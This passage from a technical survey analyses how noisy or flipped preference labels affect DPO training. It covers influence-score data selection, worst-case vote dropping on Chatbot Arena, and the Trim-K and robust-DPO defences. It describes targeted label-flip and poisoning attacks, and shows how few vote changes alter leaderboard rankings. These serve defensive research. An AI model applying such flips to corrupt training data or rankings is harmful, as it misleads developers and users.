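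They also offer a statistical explanation. If some validation labels are wrong, the resulting error in the validation gradient adds noise to every training pair's score. The noise is larger for pairs with longer gradients, so both ends of the ranking become less reliable. But this doesn't explain why the middle should train better, because if the true scores and the noise both have roughly bell-shaped distributions, the pairs with the highest noisy scores still have the highest true scores on average.

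A more likely reason is that the score predicts only the effect of a very small step. High-scoring pairs are similar by construction, since they all push the model in the validation set's average direction. Training on them alone repeats that push long after the prediction has stopped being accurate, with few other pairs to counteract it. Test loss fell early and then rose, which fits this explanation. If so, the same pairs could be valuable in a mixed dataset.

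### Cheap substitutes for the influence score

Zhang and colleagues keep only the pairs in the middle range, a rule they call the truncated influence function. Computing it requires a gradient for every pair, so they propose two substitutes that need only forward passes.

The first is the loss difference, which is a pair's loss under the current model minus its loss under an auxiliary model, made by training the current model further on the validation set. If the auxiliary model is one small gradient step away, with learning rate η, the difference is approximately η · g_val · g, which is η times the influence score with the Hessian set to the identity. Real auxiliary models are many steps away, but the correlation between loss difference and influence still reached 0.77 on a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters.

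The second substitute is the implicit reward margin, m. It had a correlation of 0.67 with influence on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The correlation is positive, even though a larger margin lowers the pair weight and so shrinks the score, because the margin also reflects how well a pair agrees with the rest of the data. Training on other pairs raises the margin of a pair that agrees with them and lowers the margin of one that doesn't. The table gives illustrative cases, with the score equal to the pair weight times the agreement.

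| Agreement with the validation direction | Margin | Pair weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | 0.88 | −0.88 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 1, after more training | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Most of the correlation comes from the opposed pairs, which have low margins and strongly negative scores. It should fade as the model memorises those pairs too, and by the fifth epoch it had fallen to 0.06 on the Llama model. The margin is therefore a usable substitute early in training but nearly useless later. The last row also shows that the middle of an influence ranking contains both pairs that the model has already learned and pairs unrelated to the validation set.

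The combined rule, LossDiff-IRM, keeps a pair only if its loss difference and its margin both fall in the middle range. After one epoch, its selection overlapped with the influence-based selection by about 77%, compared with roughly 67–70% for either substitute alone. For comparison, two unrelated selections that each kept 60% of the pairs would overlap by 60%, and selection by margin still overlapped by 55% when the correlation had fallen to 0.06.

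Computing influence scores for the 5,000 pairs with the one-billion-parameter model took about 10 hours once the validation gradients were included, up from the six hours given earlier. The two substitutes together took 5 minutes, not counting the time to train the auxiliary model. Part of this gap is due to the implementation, since Min and colleagues used LoRA to help process 100,000 gradients from a model eight times as large in about the same time as the influence scores took.

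In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained five models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, using both DPO and SLiC. LossDiff-IRM kept 50–64% of the pairs. Compared with training on all pairs, this raised the average win rate against the supervised fine-tuned model by 13.58% in relative terms, or about 9 percentage points. With DPO on Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the win rate on UltraFeedback prompts rose from 77.6% to 84.0%. Training on only the discarded pairs gave 64.3%.

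Not all of that gain depends on influence. Training on the same number of pairs chosen by an external reward model reached 82.7% on those prompts, although LossDiff-IRM led by more on some other benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues also tuned the rule's thresholds. The rule tolerated errors in the validation set fairly well. With up to 40% of the validation labels flipped, it still beat training on all the data in many cases.

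### What happened when pruning used the Hessian

In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) compared gradient similarity with scores that included the Hessian. They trained a one-billion-parameter reward model on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries from the TL;DR dataset. To save computation, they left out the original posts, so the model scored each summary without the text it summarised.

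Fein and Aranguiz-Dias used the conjugate gradient method, which finds H⁻¹g_val without forming H. It improves a guess step by step, and each step needs only the product of H and a vector, which software can compute by backpropagating twice. The method assumes that H stays fixed, but they estimated it from a new random batch of 20 pairs at every step, which must have added noise.

Removing the 10% of pairs with the most harmful influence scores and retraining raised accuracy by 1.5%. With 1,000 test pairs, that is about one standard error, and the researchers report that it was not statistically significant. Removing the pairs that gradient similarity ranked as most harmful did about as well as removing pairs at random. The researchers conclude that curvature matters for finding harmful pairs. But they report that the two methods largely agreed on which pairs were worst, so the difference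 in accuracy may be due to chance.

Gradient similarity was better than the full influence score at finding helpful pairs. Removing the 30% it ranked highest reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the top 30% by influence score left accuracy at about 56%. Zhang and colleagues found that training only on high-scoring pairs led to overfitting, and their truncated selection rule removes only part of the top of each ranking. But the pruning result shows that deleting a large share of the most helpful pairs can severely damage a model, so anyone applying the rule should trim the top cautiously and compare the result with a run that removes only the bottom.

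### How reliable are the scores in deep networks?

Doubts about influence functions predate their use on preference data. *IMU* (2025), a paper on making models forget training data, summarises a study by Basu and colleagues. The study found that a network's depth, width and regularisation affect the accuracy of influence estimates, and that the estimates often fail to predict the effect of retraining.

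Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, reached a similar conclusion for models with seven billion parameters. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on 20 harmful examples mixed with benign ones, then looked for the training examples behind its harmful answers. DataInf identified the harmful examples with 92.5% accuracy when they made up half the training set, but its accuracy fell to 7.3%, about what guessing would give, when they made up 8%. Comparing the model's internal representations of the examples gave 97.7%. Li and colleagues blame errors in the approximate inverse, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and the definition of influence, since a change in parameters need not change behaviour.

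That result seems to conflict with Min and colleagues, whose influence scores beat two detectors based on internal representations, but the two studies tested different tasks. Harmful requests resemble one another in subject, so a similarity search finds them easily. A flipped preference pair contains the same texts as a correct one, with only their order changed. Li and colleagues also assumed that the harmful examples were the most influential and did not check this by retraining without each example.

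Retraining gives a fairer test. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained a second model after removing all the training sentences they could find with a certain property, such as a grammatical construction. They then tested influence scores only on cases that the full model got right and the second model got wrong. On average, the scores favoured the removed sentences, but how strongly depended on the property. For the largest model trained on general text, up to 86% of the top ten results contained the target construction when it was "there are" with a quantifier, compared with at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, the figure was at most 35%.

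Many of the remaining results were indirectly relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for "the boy hurt himself". Of the three approximations tested, K-FAC was the most consistent and the identity Hessian was the weakest throughout. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* applied a refinement of K-FAC to models with up to 52 billion parameters, so the better approximation is feasible at scale. The comparison of the three approximations used small models and ordinary text, so it doesn't show how much K-FAC would improve the ranking of preference pairs.

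Sindlinger and colleagues also divided each gradient by its length, a common step that keeps a few large gradients from dominating. One side effect appeared in their tests on facts, where 22% of the top results were fragments without a verb, such as a place name and a date, probably because a single mention counts for more in a very short text. For preference pairs, dividing by gradient length also removes the pair weight from the score. The score then reflects how closely a pair's gradient matches the direction of the validation set's gradient, but not how large the pair's gradient is.

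Influence scores also vary with the randomness in training. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) report in *f-INE* that the same example can look critical in one training run and irrelevant in the next. They treat influence as a hypothesis test that allows for this variation, and estimate it from a single run. On instruction data for Llama-3.1-8B, they used the method to detect poisoned examples that steered the opinions the model expressed. A simpler precaution is to compute the ranking for two or three random seeds and review only the pairs that appear near the top each time.

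*Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) defends influence functions by attributing inaccurate scores to models whose validation loss changes sharply when the parameters change slightly, and proposes a correction. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) instead adopts Bae and colleagues' view that a score measures only the current model's sensitivity. This answers the theoretical objection but doesn't help predict the results of retraining.

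The strongest evidence for influence scores is that selecting data by them can change a retrained model as predicted. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad advice makes a model misbehave more broadly. Training on high-scoring examples made this broader misbehavior more common, and training on low-scoring ones made it less common. Choosing examples by influence also worked better than choosing them by how wrong and assertive they were, so the scores measured something that was not apparent from reading the examples. However, the most influential examples differed between models, as Zhang and colleagues found for the most useful preference pairs. A ranking computed on a small model may therefore not carry over to a larger one.

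## Finding small groups of pairs that decide the result

The earlier example of 52 wins in 100 showed that a close result can be fragile even when no single label has much influence, so scores for single pairs may not reveal the fragility. More votes don't necessarily help. If response A beats response B in 5,200 of 10,000 comparisons, A's share of wins is four standard errors above one half, yet removing 401 of A's wins, about 4% of the data, would put B ahead. As more votes arrive at the same win rate, the standard error shrinks towards zero, but the share of the data that must be removed to reverse the result stays at about 4%.

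Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, proposed a test of whether dropping a small share of the data, chosen to change the result the most, would change a study's conclusion. They found that this sensitivity depends on the signal-to-noise ratio and that standard errors don't reflect it. Removing less than 1% of the sample overturned the results of several economics papers.

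### How worst-case dropping works

Nobody can try every subset, since 10,000 votes contain about 8 × 10¹⁷ different groups of five. The test replaces the search with a sort. Give each pair i a weight wᵢ, equal to 1 if the pair is in the data and 0 if it is not. The fitted parameters are then a function of the weights:

θ̂(w) = the θ that minimises (1/n) Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ).

Next, express the conclusion as a number φ whose sign matters, such as A's score minus B's. The influence function gives the slope of φ in each weight,

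Iᵢ = ∂φ/∂wᵢ = −(1/n) ∇φ · H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ,

and to first order, dropping a group of pairs lowers φ by the sum of their Iᵢ. The most damaging group of a given size is therefore the one with the largest scores. If φ is positive on the full data, the procedure is:

1. Compute Iᵢ for every pair, and sort the pairs from the largest score down.
2. Add up the scores until the sum exceeds φ.
3. Drop those pairs, refit the model exactly, and check whether φ has changed sign.

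Broderick and colleagues call this approximation the Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation. In the example, the estimated reward difference is 0.08 and each of A's wins has a score of 0.000192, so the approximation predicts that 417 wins would have to be removed, close to the true 401. It is much less accurate for a lopsided result. If A wins 90 of 100 comparisons, it predicts that 198 wins would have to be removed, which is more than A has. The true number is 81. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023), which applies the test to gene data, points out that this rarely matters, because when the approximation fails for this reason, the result doesn't depend on just a few data points.

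### Two votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena fits a Bradley–Terry score for each language model to users' votes, counting a tie as half a win for each side, and ranks the models by score. The site, now LMArena, still uses Bradley–Terry, according to *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026). In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran the dropping test on votes the site had released. A model leaves the top k only if one from outside overtakes it, so they tested pairs with one model inside the top k and one outside, starting with the closest scores.

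Dropping two of 57,477 votes, or 0.003%, changed the top model. GPT-4-0125-preview rose from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-1106-preview. (The paper gives the two models in the opposite order in places, but both dropped votes were defeats of GPT-4-0125-preview, and removing a model's defeats can only help it.)

GPT-4 lost both comparisons to much weaker models. One user asked how to write Python classes that others could install, and preferred an answer from Vicuna-13b that stopped before the end. A student asked for C++ projects to put on a CV, and preferred a list from StripedHyena-Nous-7B that had little to do with C++. GPT-5.1 compared the answers and rated GPT-4's clearly better both times.

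The votes that decided the ranking were not necessarily bad. The less likely a vote is under the fitted model, the more influence it has, so a strong model's defeats by weak ones tend to come first in the sorted list, whether or not the voter had a good reason. The calculation also doesn't use the text, so any other defeat of GPT-4-0125-preview by Vicuna-13b would have had the same score.

A better explanation is that the two models were nearly tied. When Huang and colleagues dropped 1% of the votes at random, the top model changed in 23 of 100 trials. With one of the two GPT-4 models left out, it took 38 dropped votes to change the leader. With four of the top five left out, it took 63, still only 0.1% of the data. Confidence intervals gave limited protection, since even when models with overlapping intervals shared a place in the ranking, dropping 29 votes changed which models shared first.

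MT-bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, was far more robust. Claude-v1 overtook GPT-4 only after 92 of the 3,355 human votes (2.74%) were removed. Huang and colleagues suggest that expert annotators and carefully designed questions explain this. But MT-bench also has only six models, compared with 64 in the Chatbot Arena data, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences. Expert annotators are probably not the full explanation, because MT-bench votes from an AI judge were also fairly robust (40 of 2,400 removed, or 1.67%). A narrow lead can also make a ranking fragile when there are no judges. Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top NBA team.

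The test took under three minutes on a laptop-class processor to check both the top one and the top five for about 50,000 votes. It ends with an exact refit, so it never labels a robust result fragile. It can still miss fragile results, because the group chosen by sorting the scores may not be the most damaging one. One cause is masking, in which several data points have a large effect together although none stands out alone. The sum of the predicted effects can also be far from the true effect. In the earlier example of 998 wins in 1,000, the predicted effects of the two defeats add up to 1, but dropping both makes the estimate infinite. Recomputing the scores after each removal reduces the problem but requires more refits. Huang and colleagues did not do this, so a result that passes their test may still be fragile.

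### Flipped and added votes

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extends the test to flipped and added votes. Adding a vote raises its weight from 0 to 1, and flipping one is the same as dropping it and adding its opposite.

Flips are so effective because they shift the gradient of the total loss more than drops do. Let p be the fitted probability of the recorded outcome, and let x be the vector with +1 for the winner, −1 for the loser and 0 elsewhere. Dropping the vote shifts the gradient by (1 − p)x, while flipping it shifts the gradient by x, whatever p is. A flip therefore shifts the gradient twice as much as a drop in an even match, but only 1.1 times as much in an upset with p = 0.1. A flip leaves the Hessian unchanged, because the curvature p(1 − p) is the same for either outcome. Dropping a vote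 removes its curvature, so Oyarhoseini and colleagues enlarge the predicted effect of a drop by dividing it by 1 − h, where h is the vote's leverage.

The table shows how many votes each study needed to change the top model.

| Votes | Total | Dropped (Huang and colleagues) | Dropped (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) | Flipped (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
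| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena (images) | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena (web pages) | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| NBA games | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |
| MT-bench, human | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |

Any count like those in the table is best read as an upper limit on the size of the smallest group, although Oyarhoseini and colleagues describe theirs as minimums. On WebDev Arena they report 179 votes, but Huang and colleagues, who weight ties in the same way, confirmed by refitting that 18 are enough. On Chatbot Arena, flipping the two votes that Huang and colleagues dropped should also be enough, since turning a defeat into a win helps a model more than deleting the defeat.

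Adding votes had less effect. Nine added votes were enough to change the ranking on Chatbot Arena, but on Vision Arena, WebDev Arena and MT-bench the search found no group of up to 5% of the data that did so. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter criterion, under which the overtaking model's confidence interval must lie entirely above the other's. Meeting it took 13 times as many changes on average. Between ranks 22 and 23 on Chatbot Arena, the number of dropped votes needed rose from 2 to 19, which is still only 0.03% of the votes. The researchers recommend treating a fragile ranking as a reason to report results cautiously or collect more data, not as proof that the data are invalid.

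### From leaderboards to trained models

The test applies directly to the final evaluation in preference training, with no approximation needed. If a judge compares two trained models on n prompts and the winner takes k of them, with no ties, then dropping 2k − n of its wins produces a tie. For example, a model that wins 270 of 500 comparisons would tie if 40 of its wins were dropped.

In principle, the same method can find the training pairs that a neural reward model's or policy's result depends on. One defines φ as, for example, the average margin on a trusted validation set, adds up influence scores to select a group of pairs, and retrains without them. If removing the pairs reliably reverses the result, the result was fragile, even if the scores used to select them were inaccurate.

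The test is harder to run on a language model than on a leaderboard, however, and its results are less conclusive. Chatbot Arena's model has 64 scores, so software can invert its Hessian exactly, and its loss normally has one minimum, which a refit finds in moments. For a language model, the inverse is a rough approximation and each refit is a training run. A different random seed can also change the outcome, so a reversal is weak evidence until several seeds agree and removing the same number of random pairs doesn't cause it. Picking the pairs with the largest estimated effects favours those whose errors happen to be positive, so the sum of the estimates will usually overstate the effect of dropping the group. A failed search is even weaker evidence of robustness than it is on a leaderboard.

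### Computing a flip's potential damage in advance

Someone who suspects deliberate flips in training data may not know which result an attacker wants to change. Yang and colleagues therefore look for pairs whose flips could do the most damage to any result. In their log-linear model, the log-probability of a response is θ · ψ(x, y) minus a term that depends only on the prompt, where ψ is a fixed vector of features. For a preference pair, the vector v is then the feature difference

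v = ψ(x, y⁺) − ψ(x, y⁻),

which doesn't depend on θ. The gradient shift of βv that a flip causes is therefore constant throughout training, and its length,

s = β‖v‖,

is the same whichever response carries the better label. A defender can therefore compute s for every pair before training, even for pairs that an attacker has already flipped. The score measures how much a flip would matter and gives no evidence that one took place.

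Trim-K removes the K pairs with the largest scores and trains on the other N − K, where K is an upper limit on the number of flips. Write s₍ⱼ₎ for the j-th largest score. The average gradient can then differ from that of DPO on the full, clean data for two reasons:

- Surviving damage. At most K flips remain, each with a score no larger than s₍K+1₎, so they shift the average gradient by at most K · s₍K+1₎ / (N − K).
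- Trimming bias. Even with clean labels, the remaining pairs have a different average gradient from the full set. The difference is at most (K · s₍K+1₎ + s₍₁₎ + … + s₍K₎) / N.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs have score 1, the rest have score 0.2, and K is 100. Under plain DPO, 100 flips can shift the average gradient by up to 0.1. Trim-K reduces this maximum shift to 0.022 but may add a bias of up to 0.12, so the total error can reach 0.142. The limit on the bias always includes the sum of the K largest scores divided by N, which is plain DPO's worst case, so the guarantee computed from the scores alone is never better than having no defence. Trimming helps only if the actual bias is well below its limit. At the first step of DPO, for example, every pair weight is one half, which halves the limit on the bias and lowers the maximum total error to 0.082.

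Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but gives the pair at rank r the weight

exp(−(K + 1 − r) / τ) for r up to K, and 1 after that.

A τ near zero reproduces Trim-K, and a very large τ reproduces DPO. The main experiment uses K = 48,000 and τ = 20,000, which gives the top pair a weight of 0.09, and the weights rise smoothly from there to 1. This removes as much total weight as dropping about 29,800 pairs, compared with 48,000 under Trim-K.

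Yang and colleagues calculate a limit on how far the parameters can move by dividing the gradient limit by the smallest curvature of the loss in the region where training stays. Because that curvature can be tiny, they also test versions with a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², where θ₀ is the reference model's parameters. The penalty adds λ to the curvature but also pulls the model away from the clean DPO solution.

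### How trimming performed

The main experiment used 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a Reddit dataset. The policy had only 384 parameters and scored frozen sentence embeddings, so no language model was trained. Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels, which they describe as a severe stress test. The table shows each method's KL divergence from DPO trained on clean data, so lower is better. This divergence measures how well a method undoes the flips, not the quality of the answers.

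| Method | Random flips | Flips of the largest-score pairs | Flips aimed at a target policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

Trim-K's best result, 0.018, comes from an attack that flips exactly the pairs Trim-K deletes. No flips survive, so only the trimming bias remains. That bias is also 0.018 when the data are clean and the defender wrongly assumes 48,000 flips. Soft-Trim-K's bias in that case is 0.007.

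Against the targeted flips, both methods did worse than no defence. Only 42% of the flipped pairs were among the 48,000 with the largest scores. Trim-K therefore deleted 27,768 correctly labelled pairs and left the same number of flips in the data, so the share of wrong labels fell only from 30% to 25%. The penalty cut the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130, and trimming then reduced it by a further 9%. The reduction from trimming depends on the scores, since removing the same number of randomly chosen pairs gave a worse result in all ten trials. With random flips or clean data, random removal was slightly better than trimming by score.

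The features limit what the scores can detect. In 35,256 of the SHP pairs, more than a fifth, the two responses had identical features and a score of zero. This is probably because the embedding model processed only the first 256 tokens of the prompt and response together, so a long prompt could cut off both responses.

Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted test on 6,000 pairs each from SHP, Anthropic's helpful and harmless data (HH-RLHF), and UltraFeedback. The divergences below are averages over three seeds and use only two candidate responses per prompt, so they aren't comparable with those above.

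| Dataset | Flipped | DPO | Trim-K | DPO with penalty | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 5% | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| SHP | 30% | 0.110 | 0.126 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

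Trim-K without the penalty never beat plain DPO. The penalty helped greatly when 30% of pairs were flipped, but at 5% it at least doubled the divergence because the bias it added outweighed the harm from the flips. A real dataset is more likely to resemble the 5% case, where plain DPO did best of the four options.

Choosing K is also difficult. If K is too small, the guarantee fails, and if it is too large, trimming discards more good data. With 20% of labels flipped, Yang and colleagues chose K by comparing each trained model with one trained on clean labels, which a real defender would not have. This procedure chose K = 0 in 16 of 18 cases without the penalty and usually chose 32%, the largest option, with it. The chosen K therefore does not estimate how many labels were flipped.

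In a neural network, v changes during training, so scores computed at the start go out of date. Yang and colleagues tested a small network with eight hidden units on SHP, again with 30% targeted flips. Trim-K alone raised the divergence from 0.213 to 0.297. With the penalty, trimming lowered it from 0.141 to 0.115, and recomputing the scores every 500 steps lowered it to 0.106. For a full language model, each recomputation would need a gradient for every pair. Pairs with long or unlikely responses would also tend to get the largest scores, so Trim-K could delete a whole type of text from the training data, and some of those pairs may be among the most useful.

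## Correcting the loss for a known share of wrong labels

Trim-K has to delete pairs because it makes no assumption about which labels are wrong. If labels flip at random and a developer knows the flip rate ε, they can keep every pair and correct the loss instead. The two best-known corrections combine the DPO loss on a pair as labelled with the loss on the same pair with its labels swapped. Conservative DPO adds the swapped loss, and robust DPO subtracts it.

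### The two formulas

Write ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) for the DPO loss. Swapping a pair's labels reverses the sign of its margin, so the loss on the swapped pair is ℓ(−m). Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, minimises

(1 − ε) · ℓ(m) + ε · ℓ(−m).

The conservative loss uses label smoothing, a standard technique in classification. It trains the model toward a probability of 1 − ε that the label is right, rather than 1 as in plain DPO. Chowdhury and colleagues derive the same loss as an approximation to the exact loss for a label that may have flipped, which is −log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)]. By Jensen's inequality, the conservative loss is never smaller than the exact one.

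Their own proposal, robust DPO, minimises

[(1 − ε) · ℓ(m) − ε · ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

On average over random flips, this equals the DPO loss on clean labels. To prove it, suppose the correct label would give a pair the margin m. With probability 1 − ε the recorded label is correct, and with probability ε it is flipped, which swaps ℓ(m) and ℓ(−m) in the formula. The average of the numerator is therefore

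(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)] + ε[(1 − ε)ℓ(−m) − εℓ(m)] = [(1 − ε)² − ε²] · ℓ(m).

The terms in ℓ(−m) cancel, and (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε, so dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves ℓ(m). The proof doesn't depend on the shape of ℓ, so the same formula also corrects the hinge and squared losses. The formula requires the right value of ε and label flips that are unrelated to the pair's content.

The sign in the loss is worth checking before trusting a paper or code that mentions robust DPO. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) prints a plus instead of a minus and leaves out the division, so the method it tests as "rDPO" is conservative DPO.

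### How the corrections change the weights

For the logistic loss, ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m. Both corrections therefore amount to DPO plus a term that is linear in the margin:

- conservative DPO is ℓ(m) + εm, with pair weight σ(−m) − ε
- robust DPO is ℓ(m) − εm/(1 − 2ε), with pair weight σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε)

The table gives the weights at ε = 0.2, with a minus sign where training lowers the margin.

| Loss | m = −5 | m = 0 | m = 1.39 | m = 5 |
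|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.19 |
| Robust DPO | 1.33 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Exact noisy-label loss | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

Conservative DPO, like IPO, has a target margin, which is log((1 − ε)/ε), or 1.39 for ε = 0.2. Above the target, the loss pushes the margin back down with a weight of up to 0.2. Robust DPO has no target margin. Its weight approaches 1.33 on the pairs whose labels the model most strongly contradicts, which are the most likely to be mislabelled, and never falls below 0.33, even on pairs the model has already learned.

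Robust DPO gives suspect pairs more weight than DPO does, but the correction works because the settled pairs, most of which are correct, also keep influencing training. In the earlier example of 95 pairs at margin 3 and 5 pairs at margin −3, the contradicted pairs account for 51% of the total weight under DPO but only 15% under robust DPO.

Each flip does more damage under robust DPO, however. Flipping a label shifts the pair's gradient by βv under DPO, (1 − 2ε)βv under conservative DPO, and βv/(1 − 2ε) under robust DPO. At ε = 0.2, the shift is 0.6 times the DPO shift under conservative DPO and 1.67 times under robust DPO. Robust DPO can tolerate the larger shifts when flips are random, but it also amplifies flips that an attacker has selected.

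The robust loss also has no lower bound. At a margin of 20 and ε = 0.2 it is about −6.7, so a negative training loss does not indicate a bug. A model flexible enough to fit every pair separately can keep lowering the loss by raising every margin, including those of mislabelled pairs. How much this matters depends on how long training runs. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li analyse a limited number of steps because practical training rarely runs to convergence.

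### What each loss learns from noisy labels

Suppose again that response A would win 90 of 100 comparisons if every label were correct. With 20% of labels flipped at random, A keeps 72 of its wins on average and gains 2 from flipped defeats, so the data contain 74 wins. The table gives the fit to those 74 wins.

| Loss, with ε = 0.2 | Fitted probability that A wins | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|
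| DPO | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Robust DPO | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Exact noisy-label loss | 0.90 | 2.20 |

Conservative DPO fits the true preferences less closely than plain DPO does. Random flips already smooth the labels, and conservative DPO smooths them again, which on average has the same effect as raising the flip rate from ε to 2ε(1 − ε), or from 0.2 to 0.32. It is therefore better understood as a way to keep margins from growing too large, which can still improve a model that is overfitting.

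### The cost in variance, and wrong guesses of ε

Robust DPO removes the bias by magnifying the remaining signal, which also magnifies the noise. At ε = 0.2, the standard deviation of a pair's robust loss from random flips is 0.67 times the size of its margin, compared with 0.4 times for plain DPO. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the variance is bounded, but they calculate it without dividing by 1 − 2ε. Omitting the division shrinks the signal by the same factor as the noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio doesn't improve.

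For log-linear models, the proven upper bound on the estimation error grows as 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the share of wrong labels. To guarantee the same error as with clean labels, training needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs. That is 1.6 times as many at ε = 0.1, 2.8 times at 0.2, 6.3 times at 0.3 and 25 times at 0.4.

The noise can also leave the loss without a minimum. In the example, the number of recorded wins has a standard deviation of 4 across samples. In about 8% of samples, it reaches 80 or more and the robust fit is infinite. Real preference datasets often have only one label per comparison, so only parameters shared across pairs can keep the fit finite.

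An overestimate of ε has the same effect. If the true rate is ε and the developer assumes ε′, the average robust loss is

ℓ(m) + m · (ε − ε′) / (1 − 2ε′).

If the guessed share of wrong labels is too low, a little smoothing remains, but if it is too high, the extra term rewards larger margins without limit. With 74 recorded wins and a true share of 0.2, the fit changes with the guess as follows.

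| Assumed rate | Fitted probability | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 3.89 |
| 0.3 | none | infinite |

A developer who is unsure of the share of wrong labels should therefore guess low, especially when the estimate comes from an audit that may have counted honest disagreement as error.

### The original experiments and later comparisons

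Chowdhury and colleagues first tested robust DPO on a task with a known flip rate. They trained GPT-2 large on 10,000 preference pairs, with 40% of the labels flipped, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true rewards. After 1,000 steps, robust DPO had a mean reward of 0.99, as high as DPO trained on clean labels, compared with 0.88 for plain DPO and 0.83 for conservative DPO. That conservative DPO scored below plain DPO fits the argument that it smooths twice. Both corrections helped when used to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. The mean reward was 0.94 with the robust correction, 0.87 with the conservative one and 0.78 with neither.

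Some of robust DPO's advantage may come from larger steps. At the first step, the three losses produce updates that differ only in scale. At ε = 0.4, each pair starts with a weight of 2.5 under robust DPO, 0.5 under DPO and 0.1 under conservative DPO. AdamW would cancel most of this difference, as it does with the change in scale from β.

The second test used Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, where the flip rate is unknown. Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values of ε with robust DPO, chose 0.1 because it worked best, and used the same value for conservative DPO. With Llama-2-7B, robust DPO improved the win rate over the fine-tuned model by 51.2%, DPO by 45.8% and conservative DPO by 39.2%. This comparison favours robust DPO because it was the only method whose ε they tuned.

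Later results are less favourable. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback with some preference labels flipped depending on the content of the pair. The table gives each model's accuracy in ranking clean test pairs and its win rate against the fine-tuned model it started from. The last row shows their own method.

| Method | Accuracy, no added flips | 20% | 40% | Win rate, no added flips | 20% | 40% |
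|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2 | 58.6 | 51.9 | 67.0 | 56.4 | 64.4 |
| Conservative DPO | 67.2 | 59.0 | 53.9 | 66.7 | 66.1 | 67.1 |
| Robust DPO | 70.1 | 61.7 | 47.7 | 65.6 | 54.9 | 57.8 |
| Flipping-aware DPO | 73.1 | 69.8 | 70.8 | 66.9 | 66.9 | 69.8 |

Robust DPO ranked pairs better than the other two standard losses with 20% of labels flipped but worse with 40%, and it had the lowest win rate throughout. On Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, robust and conservative DPO mostly stayed within about two points of plain DPO. These tests violate robust DPO's assumption, so they don't contradict the proof, but they suggest that its guarantee is of little use when errors depend on content, as many real errors do. The win rates also look unstable, since plain DPO's rose by eight points when the share of flipped labels went from 20% to 40%.

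Sun and colleagues' scores for "rDPO" are evidence about conservative DPO. Without added label flips, conservative DPO raised the average score on two chat benchmarks from 40.7 to 42.0 for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and from 39.5 to 44.2 for a Qwen model, but made almost no difference for a Gemma model. Label smoothing can evidently help even though it doesn't remove the bias from flipped labels.

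### When the flip rate varies from pair to pair

Xu and colleagues replace the single rate ε with a separate rate εₓ for each pair. Their method, flipping-aware DPO, uses the exact noisy-label loss,

−log[(1 − εₓ) · σ(m) + εₓ · σ(−m)].

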